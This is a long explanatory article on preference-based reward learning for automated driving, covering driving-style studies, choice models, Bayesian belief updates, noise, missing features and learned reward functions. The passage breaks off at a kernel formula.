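# Learning how a car should drive from a driver's comparisons, and the problem of asking too many questions

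## Why ask drivers to compare instead of copying how they drive

Preference learning for automated driving is a family of methods for finding out how a particular person wants a car to drive when a computer steers, brakes or does both. The person watches or rides through two short stretches of driving at a time and says which was better. A program uses a series of these answers to estimate what the person cares about, and the car drives accordingly. The methods come largely from robotics, where people often find it hard to demonstrate the movements of a machine with many joints. Preference learning suits both fully autonomous cars and the assistance systems in ordinary new cars, such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance to the car in front, and lane centring, which steers. Researchers often still call the person behind the wheel the driver, even when the car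 is in control.

A car can drive safely and still frighten or bore the person inside. Its speed and following distance affect how the ride feels, and so, less obviously, does its position in a curve. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) describes artificial driving styles based on measurements of people driving on real rural roads. In a left-hand bend with a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the paper's formula puts the sporty car more than half a metre inside the centre of the lane and the passive car about four centimetres inside it. Drivers also have preferences about braking. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who pressed the accelerator four times while the car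 slowed for two successive speed limits. The driver explained afterwards that the car should have slowed later and more smoothly.

### How a score becomes a path

A trajectory is the path and speed of the car over a short stretch of driving, usually a few seconds or one manoeuvre. A feature is a number computed from a trajectory, such as average speed or closeness to other cars. A reward function is a rule that gives each trajectory a score, higher when the driver would like it better; some papers call it utility. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

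R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, φ₁ to φ_d are its features, and the weights w₁ to w_d say how much each feature counts.

The planner is the software that turns this score into driving. Basu's doctoral thesis, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (2019), describes the usual layers: one picks the route, one decides whether to change lanes, one works out the exact path, and a controller follows it. Basu merges the lane decision and the path planning into a single search. Given the state of the car and the traffic around it, the planner looks for the trajectory with the highest score over the next few time steps.

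Suppose the car has to change lanes while another car approaches from behind in the target lane. It can merge in front at speed, or slow down and merge behind. On made-up scales from 0 to 1, merging in front has a speed of 1.0 and a closeness to the other car of 0.8, while merging behind has 0.7 and 0.2. For a driver with a weight of 1 on speed and −1 on closeness, the weighted total is 0.2 for merging in front and 0.5 for merging behind, so the planner merges behind. If the weight on closeness were −0.3 instead, the totals would be 0.76 and 0.64, and the planner would merge in front.

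Personalising the car then means finding the driver's weights. Few people could state theirs, so the methods use easier questions. A query is one question to the driver, normally "which of these two trajectories do you prefer?"

### Menus, copies and inferred rewards

In cars already on sale, drivers choose much of how the car drives from a menu. With adaptive cruise control, the driver sets a speed and picks one of a few time gaps, the number of seconds between the car and the one ahead. *Online Personalized Preference Learning Method Based on In-Formative Query* (2023), from Tongji University and the Japanese company JTEKT, notes that the options are few and that drivers may struggle to understand them, particularly when the settings of several systems interact. A menu also contains only the settings an engineer thought to include. A driver who dislikes how the car takes bends may have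 no setting to change that, or may not know which setting to change.

Engineers can teach a car to imitate a driver without asking the driver to choose between options. They record how the person drives and train a program to do the same thing in the same situation. In the simplest version, called behavioural cloning, the program learns to map situations directly to control actions, such as camera images to steering angles. Basu objects that such programs do badly at long-range, goal-directed behaviour.

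Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from recordings, but uses them to infer a reward function behind the driving. It assumes that the person drives well according to this hidden function, and it searches for weights under which the recorded driving scores at least as high as any alternative. Many sets of weights meet this condition, including all zeros, which makes every trajectory tie. A common remedy, the maximum-entropy version, makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its score. This gives a reason to prefer some weights to others, and it allows for a driver who often falls short of the best. Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive compared with cloning because a planner can apply the reward function on roads where nobody recorded any driving.

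Learning from comparisons also produces a reward function for the planner, but from evidence that seems worse. A minute of recorded driving contains many small decisions about speed and steering, and Basu grants that learning from comparisons is slower than learning from demonstrations. Giving up the recordings therefore requires a reason to distrust them. When engineers use imitation or inverse reinforcement learning to personalise a car, they assume that people want to be driven the way they drive.

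### The 2017 driving-style study

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018; first presented at a robotics conference in 2017) tested that assumption. Fifteen students, most aged 18 to 24, drove a simulated 9.6-mile course with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. The course had 14 tasks, including merging onto an expressway, changing lanes behind a slow car and turning at traffic lights.

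The same students later returned as passengers for four test tasks, and the car performed each task in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and the student's own. Nobody told them that their own driving was included. Pilot participants had recognised their own driving by the jitter from the simulator's sensitive controls, so the researchers smoothed the recordings, changed the scenery and surrounding cars, and reordered the tasks. The students rated each style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and likeness to their own driving. The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score, an average of features such as following distance, braking distance and turning speed.

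Nine of the fifteen students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the students' own (p = 0.012). Yet on each task, 80 to 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, while 46 to 67% failed to identify which style was actually closest. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was their own. The correlation between the style they thought was their own and their actual style was only 0.40.

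This is real evidence against copying, but it comes from a small study, and some of the results weaken it. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On the first task, a lane change forced by a slowing car, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving, because several of them had left more room than the defensive car did. One student said of a replay of their own driving that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". The overall test also treats some sixty choices from fifteen people as separate data points, which makes the result look firmer than it is. Nine students chose a style other than their own at least once, but the other six ranked their own style first, or tied for first, every time.

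The link between liking a driving style and claiming it as one's own is also hard to interpret. The students gave both ratings in the same interview, and a person who enjoys a ride may conclude that it must resemble their own driving. Whatever explains the link, a recording of their driving was a poor guide to what many of these students wanted, and so was their stated wish for a car that drove like them. A better algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning would not help, because it would only recover more accurately the preferences behind the wrong behaviour.

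The simulator further limits these findings. It did not move, so the students could not feel braking or cornering and may have misjudged speed. Haselberger and colleagues note that some people drive more aggressively in simulators because nobody can get hurt. If the students did so, their recorded "own style" was bolder than their driving on a real road, and part of the gap between own and preferred style came from the equipment. The students also chose from only four styles, which may not have included the one they would have liked most. They rode as passengers for only a few minutes, which cannot show what they would want after six months with the car.

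### Whether later studies agree

In the strongest later test, people also rated a passive style as more comfortable, on average, than their own. Haselberger and colleagues put 42 people in a simulator on a moving platform, and lost ten of them to motion sickness. The remaining 32 steered along a five-kilometre rural road with more than 30 curves while the car controlled the speed. They were told this was to get to know the route, but the researchers were secretly recording their steering. The participants then rode the same road in four styles, in dry weather and in rain. Out of ten for comfort, the passive style averaged 8.40, a replay of the person's own steering 7.06, and a sporty style 5.80. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own steering.

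That result has a second possible explanation. People also rated a style that kept to the middle of the lane as more reliable than the replays. They may have disliked the replays partly because human steering is slightly imprecise, which they tolerate in themselves but not in a machine.

Other work suggests that not everyone wants a car that drives like a calmer version of themselves. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, trained a neural network to imitate each of 24 test drivers on a simulated highway, then made each copy more cautious or more aggressive. More than a quarter of the drivers preferred the cautious version to the copy, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version higher. Age may matter too. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated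 Driving Styles*, summarise an earlier study in which drivers aged 25 to 35 favoured replays of their own driving, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster driving of the younger group. In their own experiment, participants found a recording of a defensive human driver the most comfortable of three styles, but none of the 24 participants rode with their own driving, so the experiment did not test whether people prefer a copy of it.

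Trust seems to account for some of the spread. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) gave 103 people written descriptions of roads, weather and traffic, and asked how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to go. On average, they wanted the car to go about 3 km/h slower than they would. In the fitted line, the gap was nearly 8 km/h for people with the lowest trust in automated cars and almost zero for those with the highest, though trust explained only about 15% of the variation. Similarly, in a survey reported in Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, respondents who trusted the technology wanted a car that matched their own driving. Answers about imagined rides are weaker evidence than simulator results, but these suggest that a preference measured on someone's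 first ride may not last.

Researchers disagree about whether earlier studies show that people prefer a car that drives as they do. Delmas and colleagues read those studies as favouring the driver's own style in most situations. Haselberger and colleagues cite studies on both sides, and Schwager and colleagues still called the question open in 2026. The disagreement matters less for the choice of method than it might seem, because some people want a copy of their driving, others want something calmer, and a few want something bolder. A recording alone does not show which of these a driver wants. Comparisons can, even when the driver does want a copy.

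### The learning loop

In lane centring on a bend, for example, the program starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions, called its belief, which at first favours none of them strongly. It picks two trajectories through the same bend from the same starting point. In one, the car slows early and keeps to the middle of the lane; in the other, it carries more speed and cuts the inside. The driver experiences both and prefers the slow one. The program then raises the probability of the reward functions that score the slow trajectory higher and lowers the probability of the rest. The size of the change depends on a choice model, a formula for how likely a driver with a given reward function is to pick each trajectory. The program doesn't rule out any reward function after one answer, because people misjudge and change their minds.

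Next the program needs another pair. It can draw one at random or use active query selection, which looks for the pair whose answer should be most informative. The first answer doesn't show whether the driver disliked the speed or the position in the lane, so a useful second pair would keep the speed equal and vary the position. *Online Personalized Preference Learning Method Based on In-Formative Query* uses a simpler selection method, which pairs the driver's favourite so far with a new candidate from a trajectory pool, a fixed set of trajectories prepared in advance. The rounds continue until a stopping rule determines that the driver has answered enough questions. The planner then drives the car using the learned reward function.

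Each comparison provides very little information. It shows which of two trajectories the driver prefers, but not why or by how much. Drivers also have limited patience for answering questions.

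## How one answer changes the estimate of what a driver wants

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) combined the weighted-sum reward function with a choice model in which drivers sometimes pick the trajectory they like less. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses this combination, almost unchanged, for a car that balances speed against comfort and motion sickness.

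### From scores to choices

In compact form the weighted sum is

R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ)

where w is the list of weights and Φ(ξ) the list of feature values. For a query with trajectories A and B, the choice model turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) gives a shorter version:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)), with ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B)

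ψ lists the difference between the two trajectories on each feature, and w·ψ is A's lead in score. The driver picks A 50% of the time when the lead is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4. The formula therefore treats the driver as someone who sometimes picks the lower-scoring trajectory by mistake, but less often as the gap in score grows.

The formula is much older than self-driving cars. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) traces many methods of learning from pairs to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, the Stanford ILIAD research group's plain-language account of its own method, instead cites the psychologist Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available.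 For two options, both sources lead to the same formula.

Only the differences between A and B affect the predicted answer. If both cars average the same speed, the speed entry in ψ is zero, so the weight on speed has no effect. Even fifty answers to such queries would give no direct evidence about how fast the driver wants to go.

### Three possible drivers

Suppose a designer measures only speed and comfort, and the driver must be one of three types. A brisk driver has weights of 0.9 on speed and 0.1 on comfort, a balanced driver has 0.5 on each, and a gentle driver has 0.1 on speed and 0.9 on comfort. Before asking any questions, the program gives each type a probability of one third. It then shows the driver two trajectories, A and B. A has two units more speed than B and two units less comfort, so ψ = (2, −2). The driver picks B.

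Bayes' rule tells the program what to do with this answer:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(answer, given w)

The program multiplies each type's old probability by the chance that such a driver would have picked B. It then divides each result by their total, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

| Possible driver | A's lead, w·ψ | Chance of picking B | Belief before | Belief after |
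|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk (0.9, 0.1) | 1.6 | 0.168 | 0.333 | 0.112 |
| Balanced (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Gentle (0.1, 0.9) | −1.6 | 0.832 | 0.333 | 0.555 |

The gentle type is now five times as likely as the brisk one. The probability of the balanced type hasn't changed, because a balanced driver had a 50% chance of choosing B, the same as the program's overall prediction across all three types.

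*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) measures what an answer teaches in bits. The uncertainty in a belief is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible drivers, and the information gain is the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce it. With three equally likely types of driver, the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. After the driver picks B, it falls to 1.35 bits, a gain of about 0.23. Picking A would have gained the same, since the example is symmetrical. Either answer yields less than a quarter of the one-bit maximum for a comparison, a limit that Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh point out in *APReL*, a software library for these methods.

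The program updates the belief by the same multiplication after each further answer. If it shows a pair with the same ψ and the driver picks B again, the belief becomes 0.03, 0.26 and 0.71. If the driver picks A instead, the two answers conflict and the balanced type becomes the most likely, at 0.47 against 0.26 for each of the others.

### What the length of the weight vector means

If a driver always picks the trajectory with the higher score, multiplying all the weights by ten changes none of the driver's choices. For example, weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (9, 1) favour the same trajectory in every pair. From such answers, a program can learn only the direction of w, meaning the proportions between the weights, and not its length. If the program didn't fix the length, it would have to search among infinitely many weight vectors that represent the same preferences.

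The usual remedy is to limit the length of the weight vector. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral dissertation that sets out the method in detail, starts from a uniform belief over all weight vectors no longer than 1, which fill a solid ball when there are three weights. Mo and colleagues require the weights to be positive and to add up to 1, which also fixes the scale. This suits their features, which are all undesirable, such as motion sickness, but it would be too strict for a feature that some people like and others dislike.

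With a driver who does slip, the length starts to matter. Under the choice model, a brisk driver with weights (0.9, 0.1) picks B in the example about one time in six. With weights (9, 1), A's lead is 16 instead of 1.6, and the driver would pick B about once in nine million tries. The taste is the same, but the longer vector describes a far more consistent person. To keep taste and consistency apart, many researchers put a separate number into the formula, the noise coefficient β:

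P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ψ))

At β = 0 the driver answers at random, and as β grows the answers approach those of a perfectly consistent driver. In the three-driver example, one answer gives about 0.02 bits of information at β = 0.25, 0.23 bits at β = 1 and 0.62 bits at β = 3. However large β is, one answer gives no more than 0.67 bits, because the balanced driver has no preference between A and B and still answers at random.

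Only the product of β and w enters the formula, so a designer has to fix the scale of one before estimating the other. If β is set too high, the program needs more questions to recover from a mistaken answer. Suppose a brisk driver presses the wrong button and picks B. At β = 1, the brisk type then needs three correct answers on the same pair to overtake the balanced type. At β = 3, the mistake lowers the brisk type's probability to half a percent, and it needs seven. If β is set too low, the program gives good answers too little weight and has to ask for more of them.

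A model without β still has a noise level, set by the units of the features. If w has length at most 1 and the feature difference ψ between the two trajectories in a query has length 0.5, the model can never give the preferred trajectory more than a 62% chance of being chosen, however obvious the choice seems to the driver.

### Four features of simulated driving

Real studies need more than two features. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use four in a simple driving simulation seen from above, with one other car on the road. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives their formulas, each averaged over the trajectory:

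| Feature | Formula | Highest when the car | Usual sign of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | exp(−30d²), d = distance to the nearest lane centre | is in the middle of a lane | positive |
| Speed | (v − 1)², v = speed | is far from a speed of 1 | negative |
| Heading | cos θ, θ = angle between car and road | points along the road | positive |
| Distance to the other car | exp(−(7x² + 3y²)), x = gap across the road, y = gap along it | is on top of the other car | negative |

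The distances and speeds are in the simulator's own units. The constants 7 and 3 make the danger zone longer along the road than across it, so a car 0.3 units straight ahead counts 0.76 towards closeness, compared with 0.53 for a car the same distance to the side. Sadigh's dissertation uses a similar set of features, plus a fifth for nearing the edge of the road.

A weighted sum of such features can still be curved, because the features themselves are curves. But the choice of formulas limits which preferences the program can learn. On an empty, straight road, for example, a negative weight on the speed feature makes 1 the best speed, and a positive weight makes the best speed the one farthest from 1. No weight makes 0.8 the best speed, so the program can't learn that a driver prefers to cruise a fifth below the target, however many queries the driver answers.

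Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix by adding speed v itself as another feature, since −(v − 0.8)² equals −(v − 1)² − 0.4v plus a constant. But this adds another weight to learn, which probably means asking more questions. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh note that researchers commonly assume a linear reward with known features to keep the calculation manageable. Some later methods learn the features as well as the weights.

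### Keeping track of a belief over every possible driver

A table works for three candidate drivers, but with four weights that can each take any value, it would need a row for every point in a four-dimensional ball. Even a grid with only 100 steps per weight has 100 million points. The program therefore represents its belief by a sample of a few hundred or thousand weight vectors, packed more densely where the belief is stronger. Bıyık and Sadigh use 1,000 vectors.

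The Metropolis algorithm produces the sample by a random walk. The program starts from some weight vector and calculates its fit by multiplying its starting probability by the chance of each answer so far. It then proposes a small random step. If the new vector fits better, the walk moves there. If it fits worse, the walk moves there with a probability equal to the new fit divided by the old. Otherwise it stays put, and the program counts the old vector again. In the three-driver example, a walk at the gentle type would accept a proposed move to the balanced type 60% of the time (0.5 divided by 0.832) and to the brisk type 20% of the time, and would always accept a move from either back to the gentle type. In the long run, the walk visits each vector in proportion to the belief. Because the walk uses only ratios, the program never has to compute the total that Bayes' rule divides by, which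 is the hard part in many dimensions.

The walk works well here because the belief has a single peak, so there are no others on which it could get stuck. To speed it up further, Sadigh replaces the choice probability with a cruder rule, which Bıyık and Sadigh also adopt. When the driver picks A, the rule multiplies the probability of each weight vector by min(1, exp(w·ψ)), and when the driver picks B, by min(1, exp(−w·ψ)). This penalises weights that disagree with the answer but treats all the others alike. For the brisk, balanced and gentle drivers, the rule gives 0.09, 0.45 and 0.45, while the full formula gives 0.11, 0.33 and 0.55. The brisk type falls about as far under both, but under the cruder rule the answer no longer makes the gentle type more likely than the balanced one.

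The car needs one set of weights to drive, so Mo and colleagues use the average of the sample. After the driver's single answer in the example, the average is about 0.32 on speed and 0.68 on comfort. None of the three types has these weights, which are a compromise that reflects the remaining uncertainty about what the driver wants.

Researchers judge such an estimate by its alignment score, the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true weights:

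alignment = (w · w_true) / (|w| |w_true|)

A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means the opposite taste. The score ignores length because length can't change a perfect driver's choices. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so the score can be computed only for simulated drivers whose weights the researcher has set.

Published scores aren't always comparable. Sadigh computes the cosine for every weight vector in the belief and averages the results, while Bıyık and Sadigh average the weight vectors first and then take one cosine. If the driver in the example is gentle, the same belief after the same answer scores 0.84 by Sadigh's method and 0.94 by the other. Scores also start from different points. Before any answers, Sadigh's uniform ball scores 0, while the three-driver example scores 0.67 by the same method because all three types like both speed and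 comfort.

### When the driver cannot tell

People sometimes have no preference or can't see a difference, and if they have to choose anyway, their answer is random. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but nobody could answer it by watching.

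Bıyık and colleagues therefore add a third answer, "About Equal", with a number for the smallest difference in score that the person can perceive. One way to write this is to make each trajectory clear a margin δ before the driver picks it:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·ψ)), P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w·ψ))

The probability of "About Equal" is whatever remains after the other two answers. With δ = 1, a balanced driver in the three-driver example would give this answer 46% of the time, and a brisk or gentle driver 29% of the time. The answer therefore raises belief in the balanced type from 0.33 to 0.45. This reduces uncertainty by only 0.04 bits, but the program would lose that information if it ignored the answer and moved to the next pair.

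Bıyık tested this with 100 simulated reward functions, comparing a program that used the "About Equal" answers with one that discarded them. Using them improved learning in the driving task and two robot tasks, but made very little difference in a simpler fourth test. Offering the option also worked better than forcing a choice when the program didn't know each simulated user's margin in advance. But these users were programmed to follow the formula. A real driver might say "about equal" because the rides felt equally good, because they felt identical, or because the driver wasn't paying attention, and under the formula all of these count as a small difference in score.

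### A driver whose wishes change

Bayes' rule, as used here, gives the same estimate whatever the order of the answers. Mo and colleagues state the assumption behind this, which is that the passenger's preference doesn't change during the learning. Sadigh, writing about estimating how other people drive, observes that the same driver is more aggressive at some times than at others.

Suppose a parent who is late for work answers five queries on the way and picks the faster trajectory, A, each time. On the way home, with a child asleep in the back, the parent answers five similar queries and picks B each time. The program multiplies all ten factors together and assigns a 90% probability to the parent being a balanced driver, which is wrong for both trips.

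Mo and colleagues name two remedies, modeling how preferences change and giving old answers less weight. But if old answers count for less, the driver has to keep giving new ones. Recording the circumstances of each answer would separate the two trips, but it would leave only five answers to learn from for each trip.

### Slips that follow their own pattern

In the choice model, the chance of a slip depends only on the lead in score. If A leads by 0.2, the driver picks A 55% of the time, whatever the trajectories look like. That seems doubtful for driving. Suppose A and B are identical lane changes except that A is slightly faster, and this driver likes speed. The driver either notices the difference and picks A nearly every time, or doesn't notice and guesses. Then suppose A is much faster but also much rougher, so its speed only just outweighs its roughness. The driver sees the difference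 but struggles to weigh speed against roughness. The lead may be 0.2 in both cases, but there is little reason to expect the driver to pick A 55% of the time in both.

The model also assumes that a driver's answers are independent of one another once the weights are known. If a driver recognises a pair and repeats the earlier answer from memory, the repeat adds no information, but the probability of the gentle type still rises from 0.55 to 0.71. Similarly, if a driver tends to favour whichever ride came last, and the faster ride always comes last, the program will mistake this habit for a preference for speed. Shuffling the order turns this error into ordinary noise, which the model can handle with more questions. The effect of tiredness is harder to remove by shuffling because tiredness grows with the number of questions.

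### A feature the designer left out

The most damaging assumption is that the features include everything the driver cares about. Suppose the driver in the three-driver example is brisk but hates being close to lorries, and the designer measured only speed and comfort. In the query, A is faster but passes close to a lorry. Speed and comfort give A a lead of 1.6, but the lorry lowers A's true score by 3, so the driver picks B 80% of the time. The program has no feature for distance from lorries, so it can only attribute this choice to a taste for comfort. After the driver picks B in five such queries, the program gives a 93% probability that the driver is gentle and about 0.03% that the driver is brisk, so the car then drives too slowly for this driver even on an empty road.

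More questions of the same kind make the program more certain of its estimate without making the estimate more accurate. Questions without a lorry would help, because the driver would then start picking A. But nothing in the program favours such questions, and when the answers conflict, it can still only treat some of the answers as mistakes by the driver.

The standard four features have gaps of this kind. They don't measure harsh braking or jerky steering, so a driver who dislikes either will appear to care about something else. Bıyık's later version of the simulation has ten features, including smoothness, the closest approach to the other car and the lane the car ends up in. Existing features can also fail to capture a distinction that matters to a driver. In a study by Bıyık and Sadigh, ten people each answered 150 driving queries, and two of them judged collisions in ways the researchers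 hadn't expected. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other mistook some collisions for near misses and accepted them for the sake of speed. The closeness feature rises smoothly as the cars approach, with no jump at contact, so it can't separate a hit from a near miss either. The program's estimates of these two people's weights remained less certain than its estimates for the others.

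Motion sickness is a harder case because, as Mo and colleagues point out, it builds up over time, so acceleration at a given moment can't in general stand in for it. The same bend may be pleasant in the first minute and unbearable in the twentieth. They add a running prediction of each passenger's symptoms as a feature, and test the result on three simulated passengers, each at three levels of susceptibility. The passengers' average emotion score, a simulated measure of how content they are, improved in seven of the nine cases. One passenger enjoys speed until symptoms reach a threshold and then finds the ride intolerable. Mo and colleagues designed this passenger to strain the method, since a smooth weighted sum has no such abrupt change, and they report that preferences of this kind exposed the method's limits.

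Sadigh concedes that designers may miss a feature, in which case learning may never reach the true reward function. The dissertation gives a way to estimate the resulting error, developed to check whether a self-driving car stays safe around people whose reward functions it has learned imperfectly. Suppose the learned weights score trajectory B 0.4 higher than trajectory A, but the person picks A. Unless the person made a mistake, the difference between the learned scores must be wrong by more than 0.4. Many such answers give a distribution of the errors, which a planner can allow for. The method doesn't identify the missing feature, and it needs further comparisons from the same person. It also works only if some of the queries expose errors in the learned weights. A driver who has only seen fast rides next to lorries will agree with the wrong weights most of the time.

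## Reward functions that are not a weighted sum of chosen features

A weighted sum trades features against each other at one fixed rate. Suppose a driver likes speed on a clear road but dislikes it beside another car. If speed and closeness are each 0 or 1, this driver prefers (1, 0) to (0, 0) on the clear road, and (0, 1) to (1, 1) beside the other car. The first preference requires a positive weight on speed and the second requires a negative one, so no weights fit both. A program that can fit only weighted sums will treat one of the driver's answers as a mistake.

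A designer who foresees the problem can add speed × closeness as another feature. But four features have four squares and six pairwise products, so a reward function that includes them all has 14 weights to learn instead of four. Researchers have also tried letting the driver's answers determine the form of the function, using neural networks, Gaussian processes, models of a driver who switches between moods, and logical rules.

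### One learned feature beside four chosen ones

In the study by Sadigh and colleagues, people answered different questions in different ways, yet the program ended up with similar reward functions for all of them. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, suspected that the features were too coarse to tell the drivers apart. They kept versions of the four standard driving features, which designers had coded by hand, and added a fifth that a small neural network learns from the answers:

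r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w₄φ₄(x) + w₅φ_net(x)

Here x is the traffic situation at one moment, and the trajectory's score is the sum of r over all moments. The network takes in the car's sideways position, its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed. Each of 100 hidden units computes its own weighted sum of these four numbers and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. An output unit combines the 100 results and maps the total into the range from −1 to 1, which keeps the learned feature on roughly the same scale as the others. The network has about 600 adjustable numbers.

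To set those numbers, the program uses the choice model to calculate P_A, the probability that the driver picks trajectory A, for each query the driver has answered. It then measures how badly these predictions fit the answers, using a quantity called cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [z log P_A + (1 − z) log(1 − P_A)]

N is the number of queries, and z is 1 if the driver picked A and 0 if B. (The formula printed in the paper has sign errors.) If the model gave the driver's choice a probability of 80%, the query adds 0.22 to the sum. At 20%, it adds 1.61. The program works out how a small change in each number would affect the loss, changes all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Surprising answers have more influence, so an answer that the model rated at 20% has four times as much effect on the difference in score as one it rated at 80%. Over many rounds, the learned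 feature tends to rise in situations typical of the trajectories the driver chose and fall in those typical of the trajectories the driver rejected.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries, then 75 test queries that were the same for everyone. The researchers trained the network on each driver's first 70 answers. Because the result depends on the network's random starting values, they trained it 40 times for each driver and kept the five networks that best predicted the remaining 30 of the first 100 answers.

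The learned feature improved the predictions for every driver except driver 3, whose answers the four hand-coded features already predicted best, so there was less for a fifth feature to explain. The drivers with large gains were those whom the hand-coded features described poorly. Katz and colleagues report gains in test accuracy of 2% to 21% but don't say whether these are percentage points. If they are, the largest gain would raise a driver's accuracy from 70% to 91%; if they are relative gains, it would raise it from 70% to about 85%. Either way, the smallest gain is only one or two answers out of 75.

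The researchers also plotted the learned feature. For driver 1, it peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, and it fell close to the other car and outside the lanes. Its highest values were just to the left of the other car. The plot was the same in front of that car as behind it, because the network's only input about the other car was its distance. When the researchers added an input showing whether the gap along the road was growing or shrinking, the plot showed that driver 1 preferred to be ahead, though the extra input didn't have this effect for every driver. So a network reduces the work of designing features, but somebody still has to choose its inputs, and it can't learn a distinction that the inputs don't contain.

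With the hand-coded features alone, the best trajectories for 14 of the 15 drivers were nearly identical. The other driver's began by reversing, and that driver had often chosen trajectories that went backwards. With the learned feature, the trajectories varied more, and all except driver 3's stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The researchers took the variety as a sign of better personalisation, but they didn't ask the drivers whether they preferred their own trajectory to somebody else's.

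The study also doesn't show that a learned feature saves questions. The program chose the 100 queries to estimate the weights of the hand-coded features, and the network learned only after the questioning ended. Seventy answers carry at most 70 bits, which is very little for 600 numbers. The four hand-coded features probably account for much of the performance, and Katz and colleagues warn that a reward function made only of learned features might need too much data.

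### Keeping a belief over a network

Katz and colleagues' training produces a few good settings of the network but no probability distribution over all the plausible ones. Without that distribution, a program can't calculate which question would reduce its uncertainty most. A common substitute is an ensemble, which is several networks trained separately on the same answers. The program uses the differences between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. But it has to retrain every network after each answer, while the driver waits.

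Zhou and Biyik (2026) present a more efficient method, PreferenceEKF, in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Their standard network has two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A Gaussian belief over that many weights needs a table of how each one varies with every other, which has almost 17 million entries. Earlier work found that a network can usually learn a task by changing its weights along far fewer directions than it has weights. PreferenceEKF therefore keeps a belief over 200 directions, which reduces the table to 40,000 entries.

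To find the directions, the program first trains the network on eight answered queries and saves 200 snapshots of its numbers along the way. A standard matrix calculation extracts the main directions in which the numbers moved. From then on, every candidate network has the form

W = W₀ + A·z

where W₀ is the last snapshot, A holds the directions and z is a list of 200 coordinates. The program's belief covers only z.

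The update comes from the extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers have long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the unknown thing is z, and each answer is a measurement. The program predicts the probability p of an answer, sees the actual answer y, which is 1 or 0, and corrects its estimate:

new mean = old mean + K(y − p)

The gain, K, controls the size of the correction. It depends on how uncertain the program still is about z and on how much a small change in z would alter the predicted probability. A probability near 50% changes most and one near 0 or 100% hardly changes, so the program tends to learn most from pairs where its prediction was near 50%. After the correction, it narrows its belief about z and does not go back to earlier answers. Before each new answer, it widens the belief very slightly so that new answers can still change it.

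To choose a question, the program draws 100 values of z, turns each into a full network, and looks for the pair of trajectories that should be most informative to compare. In tests on 12 simulated robot tasks, each with 60 queries after the initial eight, learning took about 12 minutes per run with active query selection. Ensembles took roughly five times as long, and a slower sampling method took 780 minutes. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers significantly better than ensembles and two other methods, and about as well as the slower sampling method.

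The evidence that the method can ask fewer questions is weaker. Actively chosen queries gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.077). The tasks included making robots run, twirling a pen with a robot hand and solving mazes, but not driving, and a program generated nearly all the answers. When Zhou and Biyik used real human answers from a crowd-sourced collection, no method predicted them well. They suggest that the labels mixed many people's tastes, whereas their method assumes a single person. That is plausible, but the method remains untested on answers from one real person. They also found it sensitive to its noise settings, which would be hard to tune in a car with no spare answers.

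### Similar trajectories, similar scores

A Gaussian process makes no commitment to a formula with a fixed number of weights. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, still describe each trajectory by a few features, but allow the score to be almost any smooth function of them:

R(ξ) = f(Φ(ξ))

Before any answers, the program treats the scores of all trajectories as unknown numbers that vary together. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the scores of two trajectories are tied. For trajectories with feature lists a and b, it is

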